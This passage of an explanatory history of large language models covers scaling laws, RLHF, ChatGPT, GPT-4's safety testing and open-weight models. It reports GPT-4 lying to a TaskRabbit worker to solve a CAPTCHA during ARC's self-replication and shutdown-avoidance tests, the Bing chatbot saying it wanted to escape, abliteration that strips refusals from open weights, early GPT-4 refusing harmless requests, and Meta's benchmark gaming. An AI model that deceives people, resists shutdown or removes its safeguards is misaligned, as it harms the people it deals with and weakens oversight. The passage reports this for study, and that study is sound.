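By early 2022 DeepMind had evidence that all of these models were too large. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In one of their three methods, they fixed a compute budget and used it to train models of many sizes. Since compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, the larger models were trained on less text. Loss reached a clear minimum at an intermediate size, because the smallest models lacked capacity and the largest were trained on too little text. The researchers repeated this for nine budgets to see how the best size changed with compute.

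Another method was to fit all the results with one formula:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. For a fixed compute budget C, the loss is lowest when N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). The fitted values of α and β were close, so both exponents are about one half. With ten times the compute, the model and its training text should therefore each be about 3.2 times as large.

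The three methods gave exponents for size of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with 0.73 from Kaplan and colleagues. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Laboratories usually lower it on a schedule during training. Kaplan and colleagues used a schedule of the same length for every run, so when they measured the loss partway through, the steps were still large and the loss was higher than in a run planned to end there. As a result, they underestimated how well short runs could perform. Many of their models also had under 100 million parameters, and the trend bends slightly at larger sizes.

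DeepMind tested its conclusion by training Chinchilla, with a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times as much text:

- Gopher: 6 × 280 billion × 300 billion = 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP
- Chinchilla: 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion = 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP

By this rule, Chinchilla used 17% more compute than Gopher, though DeepMind describes the two budgets as equal. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0% and GPT-3 scored 43.9%. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 subjects and worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics.

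This is strong evidence, though it rests on only two large runs. DeepMind also gave Chinchilla a different optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters), which helped somewhat. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI found that the paper's published fit of the formula did not match its own data. When they refitted the formula, they again got about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla had made famous.

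| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute by the rule (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |

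By this standard, a model of GPT-3's size should have processed about 3.7 trillion tokens, 12 times as many as it did.

*EfficientLLM* (2025) notes that the exact ratio may vary, and laboratories later deliberately went well beyond it. Llama 3.1 was trained on 39 tokens per parameter, and DeepSeek-V3 on 400 per active parameter. The rule of 20 gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards. Chinchilla needs about a quarter as much computation as Gopher to generate each token. A laboratory that expects millions of users can therefore save money overall by training a smaller model on more tokens than the rule recommends.

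### "Stochastic parrots"

The best-known criticism of size came in March 2021, a year before Chinchilla, when Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which asked whether language models could be too big. They objected to the energy used in training and to web datasets that were too large to document and heavily over-represented some groups' views. They also argued that language models string words together by probability without understanding their meaning, and that readers trust the text too much because they supply the meaning themselves. They wanted researchers to weigh these problems before building a model and to curate their data.

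Gebru co-led an AI ethics team at Google, which had asked its employees to withdraw the paper or remove their names from it. She left in December 2020; she says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored work on making models more efficient and less biased. A group of Google engineers later estimated that training GPT-3 had emitted about 550 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and argued that a better choice of model, chips and data centre could cut such emissions by a factor of 100 or more. The language researcher Yoav Goldberg objected that most of the harms in the paper did not depend on size.

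DeepMind's measurements mostly support Goldberg on this point. Rae and colleagues found that larger models continued abusive prompts with more abusive text, though the increase levelled off at about 7 billion parameters. Without such prompts, abusive text was rare at every size. Bias linking gender to occupation did not consistently rise or fall with size, so scale did not solve that problem.

Chinchilla's success partly supported the critics, because it showed that laboratories had made their models needlessly large. But the remedy was to train on several times more text, which makes the problem of undocumented data worse. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that datasets of trillions of tokens would contain more private information and abusive language.

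### Access through an API

OpenAI had released GPT-2's weights in stages, but it kept GPT-3's weights private and offered access through an API. It opened the API to a limited group of users on 11 June 2020, two weeks after publishing the GPT-3 paper. Developers sent prompts to OpenAI's servers and received the model's text in return. They had to apply for access, and OpenAI reviewed the software they built with it before they could offer it to the public.

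OpenAI presented GPT-3's release through an API partly as a safety measure, though it also let the company charge for the model. All prompts and outputs passed through OpenAI's own computers, so it could look for abuse, limit how much text an account generated, and cut off a customer. It could also change the model for everyone at once, as it did in January 2022 when it made InstructGPT, a version better at following instructions, the default. A company can't do any of this once people have downloaded the weights.

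OpenAI did find misuse through its monitoring. In March 2022 the company reported that it had mainly expected disinformation but had found spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. In 2021 it had also discovered that some players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, were generating sexual stories about children, and it told the game's maker to act.

An API also has drawbacks for safety. OpenAI could see what GPT-3 wrote but not where customers posted it. Researchers could not look inside the model, and at first OpenAI did not disclose which sizes it was selling. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, worked out the sizes from test scores in May 2021. OpenAI shut down the original GPT-3 models in January 2024, so nobody outside the company can repeat experiments on them.

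### Open copies

EleutherAI was also trying to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. In June 2021, a year after the API opened, it released GPT-J, which had 6 billion parameters and performed about as well as the GPT-3 version of similar size. Meta announced OPT in May 2022, with up to 175 billion parameters. Anyone could download the smaller versions, but only approved researchers could get the largest. In July 2022 BigScience, a collaboration of over 1,000 researchers, released BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters that it had trained on a French public supercomputer. Anyone could download it under a licence that forbade certain harmful uses, although BigScience had no way to watch for them.

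A model of GPT-3's size became freely available 26 months after the GPT-3 paper, compared with six months for GPT-2. The main reason was probably cost, since GPT-3 took about 130 times as much compute. The delay would have been shorter if the open developers had known about Chinchilla when they planned their models. OPT and BLOOM copied GPT-3's proportions, with only one or two training tokens per parameter, but in February 2023 the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama beat GPT-3 on most tests.

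OpenAI's control over its customers weakened even sooner, because they could switch to any model that was good enough, including a closed one. The Israeli company AI21 Labs began offering Jurassic-1, a model with 178 billion parameters, through its own API in August 2021. AI Dungeon's maker later replaced GPT-3 with a competing model.

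## ChatGPT and GPT-4: human feedback and six months of testing

GPT-3 was an awkward product because it continued text when customers wanted it to follow instructions. When OpenAI's researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it wrote three more story assignments. OpenAI made InstructGPT to fix this. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers had first tried RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, and later on models that summarise text. OpenAI went on to use it for ChatGPT and GPT-4.

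### InstructGPT in three steps

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, to write good answers to prompts. Some prompts came from people trying out models on OpenAI's website, and the contractors made up others. OpenAI then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with their answers, called "demonstrations", to produce the supervised model.

In the second step the contractors judged answers instead of writing them. For each prompt in a set of about 33,000, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, each with a better and a worse answer. OpenAI used the pairs to train a reward model, a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that outputs a score instead of text. Training made this quantity as small as possible, on average over the pairs:

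−log σ(r_better − r_worse)

Here r is an answer's score, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns a difference in scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. In a test, reward models predicted about 72% of the choices of the contractors who had trained them and 70% of other contractors' choices. That is close to the best anyone could expect, since the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

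The third step was reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts, and it needed no further human judgements. The model wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation adjusted the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. The algorithm tried to increase

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

In this formula, x is the prompt and y is the answer. The model in training gives the answer a probability of π, and the supervised model gives it π₀. The log term penalizes drifting away from the supervised model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the model in training is ten times as likely as the supervised model to give an answer, that answer loses 2.3β points. The reward model only approximates the contractors' judgments, so without the penalty, training could produce strange answers that get high scores but that no person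 would like.

RLHF made the model worse at some older benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax" and worried that a large drop in performance would tempt developers to use models without such training. They removed most of it by mixing ordinary next-token prediction on GPT-3's pretraining text into the third step, which worked better than increasing β.

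### What the raters preferred, and what it cost

OpenAI tested the models on prompts from customers whose data it had not used in training. Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt. They even preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which is over 100 times as large.

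Training the supervised model took 4.9 petaFLOP-days and training the final InstructGPT took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. With less than 2% of the original compute, OpenAI made an improvement that its customers noticed more than they noticed a hundredfold increase in size. This also affected the pace of releases, because a laboratory could now offer a noticeably better model without a new pretraining run.

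The raters were mostly the same contractors who had supplied the training data, but a separate group who had supplied none preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often. This suggests that the model hadn't merely learned the first group's tastes. However, OpenAI had hired both groups through the same firms, and the contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. Ouyang and colleagues say that they trained the model on the preferences of these contractors, OpenAI's researchers and its customers, and don't present those preferences as human values in general.

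Answers that people prefer can also still be false or harmful. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only what is in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It wrote about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respect, about as much when the prompt gave no such instruction, and more when the prompt asked for toxic text. It did no better than GPT-3 on tests of social bias. InstructGPT usually did what the user asked even if it was harmful, because OpenAI had told the contractors to put helpfulness first during training. It also tended to answer questions with false premises as if the premises were true. For example, when the researchers asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories.

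### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". It was a sibling of InstructGPT that held a conversation (OpenAI, 2022). Trainers wrote whole dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these dialogues with the InstructGPT data. Trainers also ranked alternative replies from real chats with the bot. The underlying model, from the GPT-3.5 series, had finished training early in 2022.

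Little of this was new to researchers, who could read about the method since March. But ChatGPT let anyone with an account type into a web page and ask follow-up questions. It also handled false premises better than InstructGPT. When OpenAI told both models that Christopher Columbus came to the United States in 2015, InstructGPT wrote that he was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506.

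OpenAI warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible nonsense, and gave three reasons this was hard to fix. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against, and training for caution made the model refuse questions it could answer. Example answers written by human trainers could also contribute to the problem, because the ideal answer depends on what information the model has, but trainers write from their own knowledge. A model that imitates those answers may learn to state facts it has no basis for. ChatGPT was also long-winded, partly because trainers preferred answers that looked thorough.

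OpenAI published no system card for ChatGPT. The company used a separate program to warn about or block some unsafe content, asked users to report problems, and ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in API credits. It called this approach "iterative deployment", in which each release should provide lessons for the next. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, describing the chatbot as an "early demo of what's possible".

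The ChatGPT demo grew faster than anything OpenAI had released before. It reached a million sign-ups in five days. GPT-3 had taken about 24 months, according to a remark by Altman quoted in *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT*. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

Several rivals already had similar chatbots. DeepMind had recently described Sparrow, which also learned from human feedback and could search the internet, but the public could not use it. Google had LaMDA. After ChatGPT's success, Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023 and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March. Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI, launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine on 7 February.

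Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, had built its chatbot Claude before ChatGPT came out but chose not to release it until 14 March 2023. In a paper later that year, Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, praised Anthropic for waiting until another company had a similarly capable product, and so avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off. Anthropic's restraint may well have avoided adding to the race for a few months, but it could not prevent one, because OpenAI did not have to wait too.

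Bing's chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet announced. In a long conversation with the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose, it called itself Sydney, said it wanted to escape the search engine, and told him it loved him (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft then restricted the chatbot's responses. *OpenAI warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* (Dixit, 2023) describes a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had cautioned Microsoft against launching the chatbot too early. Users therefore saw this behavior from the first public version of GPT-4 about a month before OpenAI published any account of the model's safety.

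### GPT-4: a forecast, exam results and a closed report

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, the same day as Claude. The model could take images as well as text as input. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) opens its results with a forecast. Shortly after the training run started, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss with a formula fitted to much smaller models:

L(C) = aC^b + c

C is training compute, b is negative, and c is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. The smaller models each used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, yet the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI measured the loss on its internal code, which was not in the training set.

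Loss says little about skills, as GPT-3's sudden success at addition had shown, so OpenAI also tried to forecast a skill. It used HumanEval, a set of short programming problems in Python. The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that work. OpenAI found that, on average over a group of problems, it roughly followed

−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

where E stands for the average and α and k are positive constants. As compute grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and the pass rate rises towards 100%. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the others into six groups by difficulty, and recorded its predictions before training ended. Models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute gave good forecasts for five groups. On the easiest problems GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

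This method improved on forecasting loss alone, but it works only for problems that every smaller model used to make the forecast can solve at least once in many attempts. It can't forecast a skill that small models lack altogether, and a dangerous ability could be of that kind. OpenAI conceded that some abilities remained hard to predict, such as performance on a task called hindsight neglect, in which a model must judge whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had done worse on this task than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

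The table compares GPT-4 with GPT-3.5. Percentiles show how each score would rank among human candidates.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| US bar exam for lawyers | 213 of 400 (about 10th percentile) | 298 of 400 (about 90th) |
| Law school admission test (LSAT) | 149 (about 40th) | 163 (about 88th) |
| US biology olympiad, semifinal | 43 of 150 (31st–33rd) | 87 of 150 (99th–100th) |
| Advanced Placement calculus (grades 1 to 5) | 1 | 4 |
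| Advanced Placement English literature (grades 1 to 5) | 2 | 2 |
| Competitive programming (Codeforces rating) | 260 (below 5th) | 392 (below 5th) |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| School word problems (GSM-8K) | 57.1% | 92.0% |
| Short Python programs (HumanEval) | 48.1% | 67.0% |

OpenAI did not train GPT-4 specifically for the exams. If some of an exam's questions had appeared in its training data, OpenAI also scored the exam without them and reported the lower of the two results. The score on school word problems is less reliable, because OpenAI had included part of that benchmark's practice set in the pretraining text. The bar exam result became famous, but Eric Martínez, a researcher at MIT, later argued that the comparison group included many people retaking the exam after failing it. He estimated that GPT-4 scored below the 69th percentile of a more typical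 group.

Human feedback contributed almost nothing to these scores. The pretrained model and the RLHF model did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, so the knowledge came from pretraining. When the pretrained model gave an answer a probability of 70%, it was right about 70% of the time, but post-training with RLHF made its probabilities much less reliable.

Users noticed a smaller difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 than the exam scores might suggest. On 5,214 prompts from ChatGPT and the API, raters preferred GPT-4's answer 70% of the time. Raters had preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but the prompts were different, so the comparison is loose.

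OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, design, hardware, training compute, dataset and training method. It gave two reasons, "the competitive landscape" and the safety implications of such large models, and promised to share more with third parties who could advise it on how much to disclose. Altman later said that training had cost more than $100 million, and press reports put the model's size at about a trillion parameters. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, compared OpenAI's scientific communication to press releases. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher there, called GPT-4 a dead end for science because nobody else could build on it. OpenAI didn't say how much weight each reason had, and only the safety reason would justify withholding details of the dataset from people who study bias.

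### Testing from August 2022 to March 2023

Alongside the closed report, OpenAI published a long system card describing what testers found. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI began recruiting outside experts that month. OpenAI says it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch. ChatGPT came out in the middle of this period, so OpenAI already had a much stronger model while the public was getting used to GPT-3.5.

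More than 50 experts tried to make GPT-4 misbehave, a practice known as red teaming. Their fields included cybersecurity, chemistry, biological and nuclear risks, disinformation, law and education. OpenAI acknowledged that most had ties to English-speaking Western countries and that its choice of experts probably favored risks that academics and AI companies already worried about. The experts tested successive versions of the model, and the system card compares an early one, which followed instructions but had few safeguards, with the one OpenAI launched.

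Testers studying weapons risks asked GPT-4 and ordinary search engines the same questions. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without losing accuracy. It could modify known harmful compounds, but the testers could not get it to design new ones. Its long answers were often vague or wrong. In cybersecurity, it could explain flaws in short pieces of code and draft convincing phishing emails, but it was poor at writing programs to exploit the flaws.

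One tester connected GPT-4 to other software, including a search tool for scientific papers, a planner for chemical synthesis and a program that checked whether a supplier sold a compound. The tester asked it to find a purchasable alternative to a leukaemia drug, and it did. The tester then ordered one of the proposed chemicals. The supplier required a university or laboratory address, but the parcel arrived at the tester's home. The drug was harmless, but the same steps could be used to look for substitutes for a dangerous substance. Testers would have missed this if they had only asked GPT-4 questions.

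The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4, with a cloud computing account and a little money, could earn more on its own, copy itself to new servers and avoid shutdown. ARC ran the model in a loop that let it write out its reasoning, run code, read the results and hand tasks to copies of itself. Individual tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open language model on a new server and hiding traces of its activity.

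In one test, GPT-4 asked a worker on the gig platform TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its notes that it should hide that it was a robot and invent an excuse, then replied that it had a vision impairment. The worker then solved the CAPTCHA. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later pointed out that people had given the model more direction and hints than the system card suggested. The episode shows that GPT-4 could produce a lie to complete a task, but it is weak evidence that the model would have carried out such a plan unaided.

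ARC concluded that GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating itself, but it had tested only earlier versions and could not fine-tune them for the task. OpenAI said that the final model had a longer context (the amount of text it can take in) and solved some problems better, improvements relevant to what had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI also said that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final version and do fine-tuning, but it released GPT-4 without waiting for either.

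OpenAI used the experts' findings to retrain the model. It added harmful requests to the RLHF data and had a copy of GPT-4 grade the answers. The copy used a rubric to put each answer in a category, such as a refusal in the right style, an evasive refusal, forbidden content or a safe reply. Training then rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The reward for answering was necessary because early GPT-4 could be too cautious. For example, it refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes, while the launch version suggested duty-free shops.

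The launch version of GPT-4 complied with 82% fewer requests for forbidden content than GPT-3.5. On prompts likely to draw abusive text, it produced such text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. But when testers asked for an antisemitic statement that Twitter would not remove, the early version listed euphemisms, and the launch version still wrote an antisemitic statement, though a milder one. Users could also get round the safeguards with carefully written prompts.

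Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* relays an April 2025 *Financial Times* investigation in which an anonymous source familiar with GPT-4's testing said that testers found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. The article does not specify which ones. If the account is right, a test period of a few weeks would have missed them.

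The version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released had not itself been tested for six months. OpenAI ran its adversarial tests of that version on 10 March 2023, four days before release, though it had already tested several similar versions. The six months gave OpenAI time to find and fix problems, but each fix produced a new model, so the later versions had less testing.

OpenAI says it began letting outside organisations evaluate models before release with GPT-4. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes its terms as of that year. OpenAI offers testers payment that never depends on their results, but they must get written approval before publishing and treat everything an unreleased model writes as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews their work for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The template contract for GPT-2 gave testers more freedom, since it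 let OpenAI block publication only on safety grounds.

### The call for a pause

Eight days after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter calling on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It proposed that they use the time to agree on safety rules and that independent experts check compliance. If the laboratories refused to stop, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. Thousands of people signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk.

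Altman did not sign and said OpenAI already gave priority to safety. The inventor Ray Kurzweil thought a worldwide pause was unachievable. Bender and Gebru, who had criticized language models as "stochastic parrots", argued with their co-authors' support that the letter focused on imagined future machines and neglected the harm companies were already doing. No major laboratory announced a pause. Within about a month, Musk's new company, xAI, had bought several thousand AI chips.

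OpenAI's system card partly supports the signers. The company gave its fear that competition would lower safety standards as one reason for its six months of work. It also asked forecasters with good track records how the manner of GPT-4's release might affect the race. They predicted that either waiting another six months or announcing the model more quietly than GPT-3 would slow the race down. OpenAI released the model without the extra wait. A company that waits alone loses customers to its rivals, which is why the letter asked everyone to stop at once and why Kurzweil's objection was serious.

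### The Bing test in India

Microsoft describes a joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI that reviews powerful models before their first release. The companies set up the board's processes in 2021, and Microsoft says they used them for GPT-4. But in April 2026 *The New Yorker* reported that Microsoft had quietly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022, before Bing's official launch and without the board's clearance. According to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, OpenAI had advised against the test, and the magazine drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews.

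These accounts don't necessarily conflict, because the board may have reviewed GPT-4 after the test had begun. Parts of the story had come out much earlier, in February 2023, when Fortune reported that users in India seemed to have encountered the chatbot months before Roose did, and Semafor criticised Microsoft for not disclosing the test or what it learned from it. If *The New Yorker* is right, the users in India got GPT-4 while OpenAI's experts were still looking for its dangers. OpenAI couldn't make Microsoft, which had its own copy of the model, wait for that work to finish.

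### GPT-4o and the single week

In 2023 OpenAI promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously, and it set up a "preparedness" team to look for abilities that could cause a catastrophe, such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI's first major opportunity to apply the team's new procedure was GPT-4o, a faster model that works with speech and images as well as text. OpenAI released it on 13 May 2024.

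Two months later, *The Washington Post* reported that the team had compressed its evaluations into one week to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. Three people familiar with the matter said staff had felt under pressure, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process." Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the control of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

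OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She said OpenAI had run extensive internal and external tests, had held back some audio and visual features for further safety work, and would allow more time in future. A member of the preparedness team confirmed the evaluations had taken one week. He thought this was enough time to complete them but called the timing "squeezed" and said the team was rethinking its approach.

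He also said the team had prepared by rehearsing the tests for a few weeks and booking human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had warned the advisers who review the results that they would have little time. In April it had also agreed with OpenAI's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

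Both sides therefore agree that the tests took a week but disagree about whether that was enough. The contrast with GPT-4's six months is smaller than it looks, because those months included retraining, while the week covered only the catastrophic-risk tests of a nearly finished model. Employees also expected GPT-4o to pass. The fallback was sensible, but it could help only if a problem showed up within days, and GPT-4's dangerous capabilities had reportedly taken two months to appear. By April 2025, according to Windows Central, testers of OpenAI's upcoming o3 model might get less than a week. OpenAI said this was because it had automated some of the tests.

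## Llama, DeepSeek and other families with downloadable weights

OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3 and GPT-4 private. Meta, Mistral and several Chinese companies published the weights of their own models from 2023 on, and by 2026 the best downloadable models were months behind the best closed ones.

### What changes when the weights are public

A closed model usually has two layers of protection. Its maker trains the model to refuse some requests, and also runs separate programs that check prompts and answers, monitors use, and can ban users. A download contains only the model, so the second layer is lost. The refusals remain, but they are learned behavior stored in the parameters, and a user can train the model further until it stops refusing. A quicker method, abliteration, finds the direction in the model's vectors associated with refusal and removes it. If someone later discovers a dangerous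 ability, the maker cannot recall the copies.

Open weights also have benefits, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, describes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Users can run the model privately, adapt it and pay only for the computing. Nobody else can change or withdraw their copy, so researchers can repeat an experiment years later, which they can't do with the original GPT-3. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires access to the model's parameters.

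Open weights also make customers less dependent on a few firms. The finance company Revolut had 2,000 engineers programming with a Chinese model on its own servers, according to Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA*.

### Meta: from Llama to Muse

Meta announced Llama on 24 February 2023, in four sizes up to 65 billion parameters, and gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. A week later, on 3 March, someone shared the weights as a torrent, and a link appeared on the forum 4chan. Meta got Hugging Face to take down copies and GitHub to take down a download script, but by then the weights had spread through online AI communities.

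The same month, Stanford researchers fine-tuned the smallest Llama into Alpaca, which performed about as well as a commercial model in OpenAI's GPT-3 series. The fine-tuning cost little, which was good for university research, but fine-tuning a model for a harmful purpose is just as cheap.

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 in sizes of up to 70 billion parameters, under a licence that allowed most commercial uses. The licence forbids some uses, and the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, disputes Meta's use of the term. Meta published each size both as a chat model and as a pretrained base model without refusal training.

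Llama 3 followed in April 2024. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version on 15 trillion tokens, 75 times as many as Chinchilla's rule suggests. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said this version was nearly as powerful as the largest Llama 2. Llama 3.1 arrived on 23 July 2024 with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. By the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training it took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost four times the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

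Llama 4, released on 5 April 2025, damaged Meta's reputation. Meta announced that the model had beaten GPT-4o on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. But the score came from an unreleased "experimental chat version" that Meta had optimised for conversation. Outsiders could download and test only the public version. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer and promised to change its own policies. Some users also accused Meta of training on benchmark questions, which it denied. Meta never released Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, which had about 2 trillion parameters.

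A year later Meta replaced Llama in its chatbots with Muse Spark, the first of its mostly closed Muse models. Epoch AI dates Muse Spark to 8 April 2026 and gives it 155 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, above every open model of the time. Meta had done more than any other company to make open weights normal in the United States, but it no longer released the weights of its best model.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million figure

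DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, averaged its results on four benchmarks of the period and got 94.1, compared with 95.5 for GPT-4o and 86 for Llama 3.1. Its pretraining took less than a tenth of Llama 3.1's compute, mainly because its mixture-of-experts design uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Running it still takes about 670 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter, far more than a home computer has.

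DeepSeek reported a training cost of $5.576 million, which is the 2.788 million chip-hours of the final run multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It covers pretraining, further training on longer texts, and post-training. It leaves out salaries, earlier research, and the experiments DeepSeek used to choose the design, algorithms and data. The figure is a fair estimate of the cost of repeating the run with those choices already made, but not of what DeepSeek spent to develop the model. Some people compared it with the whole budget of an American laboratory, which includes the kinds of spending that DeepSeek's figure leaves out.

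### Mistral, gpt-oss and the Chinese families

The French company Mistral released its first open model, with 7 billion parameters, in September 2023, followed that December by Mixtral, an early open mixture-of-experts model. OpenAI returned to open weights on 5 August 2025 with gpt-oss, which came in versions of about 120 and 20 billion parameters. The larger version scored 141 on Epoch AI's index, while GPT-5, the closed model OpenAI released two days later, scored 150.

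By 2026 the strongest open models were Chinese.

| Model | Laboratory | Launch in 2026 | Total parameters | Active per token | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | DeepSeek | preview 24 April, official version 13 August | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | open |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 16 July | 2.8 trillion | not listed | published after launch, custom licence |
| Qwen3.8 | Alibaba | early August | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | open, Alibaba's own licence |
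| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 14 August | 744 billion | 40 billion | published about two weeks later, with conditions |
| GLM-5.4 | Z.ai | 23 November | about 750 billion | not listed | promised, no date |

Most of these families also include smaller models. In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) thought DeepSeek-V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, was more impressive for its size than the Pro version. The largest Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion parameters (TechNode, *Alibaba launches Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters*, 2026), but Alibaba also published a version with 27 billion. The smaller model has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, while the largest model's licence sets extra conditions for some large commercial services, according to Diario TI's *Alibaba abre Qwen3.8-27B para despliegues en infraestructura propia*.

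The size column is harder to interpret for GLM-5.4 because the model passes each token through 28 of its layers twice (Mynavi News, *「GLM-5.4」発表*, 2026), which deepens the processing without adding parameters. Z.ai says this makes the model as capable as one with 2 to 3 trillion parameters, though it published no benchmarks at launch. Running layers twice also doubles their arithmetic, so the rule of 6 × parameters × tokens would underestimate the model's training compute.

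Chinese laboratories were also releasing models quickly. Ten Chinese companies launched 16 models in September 2026, according to a count by the newspaper Nikkei, cited by NDTV.

### Government evaluations and their critics

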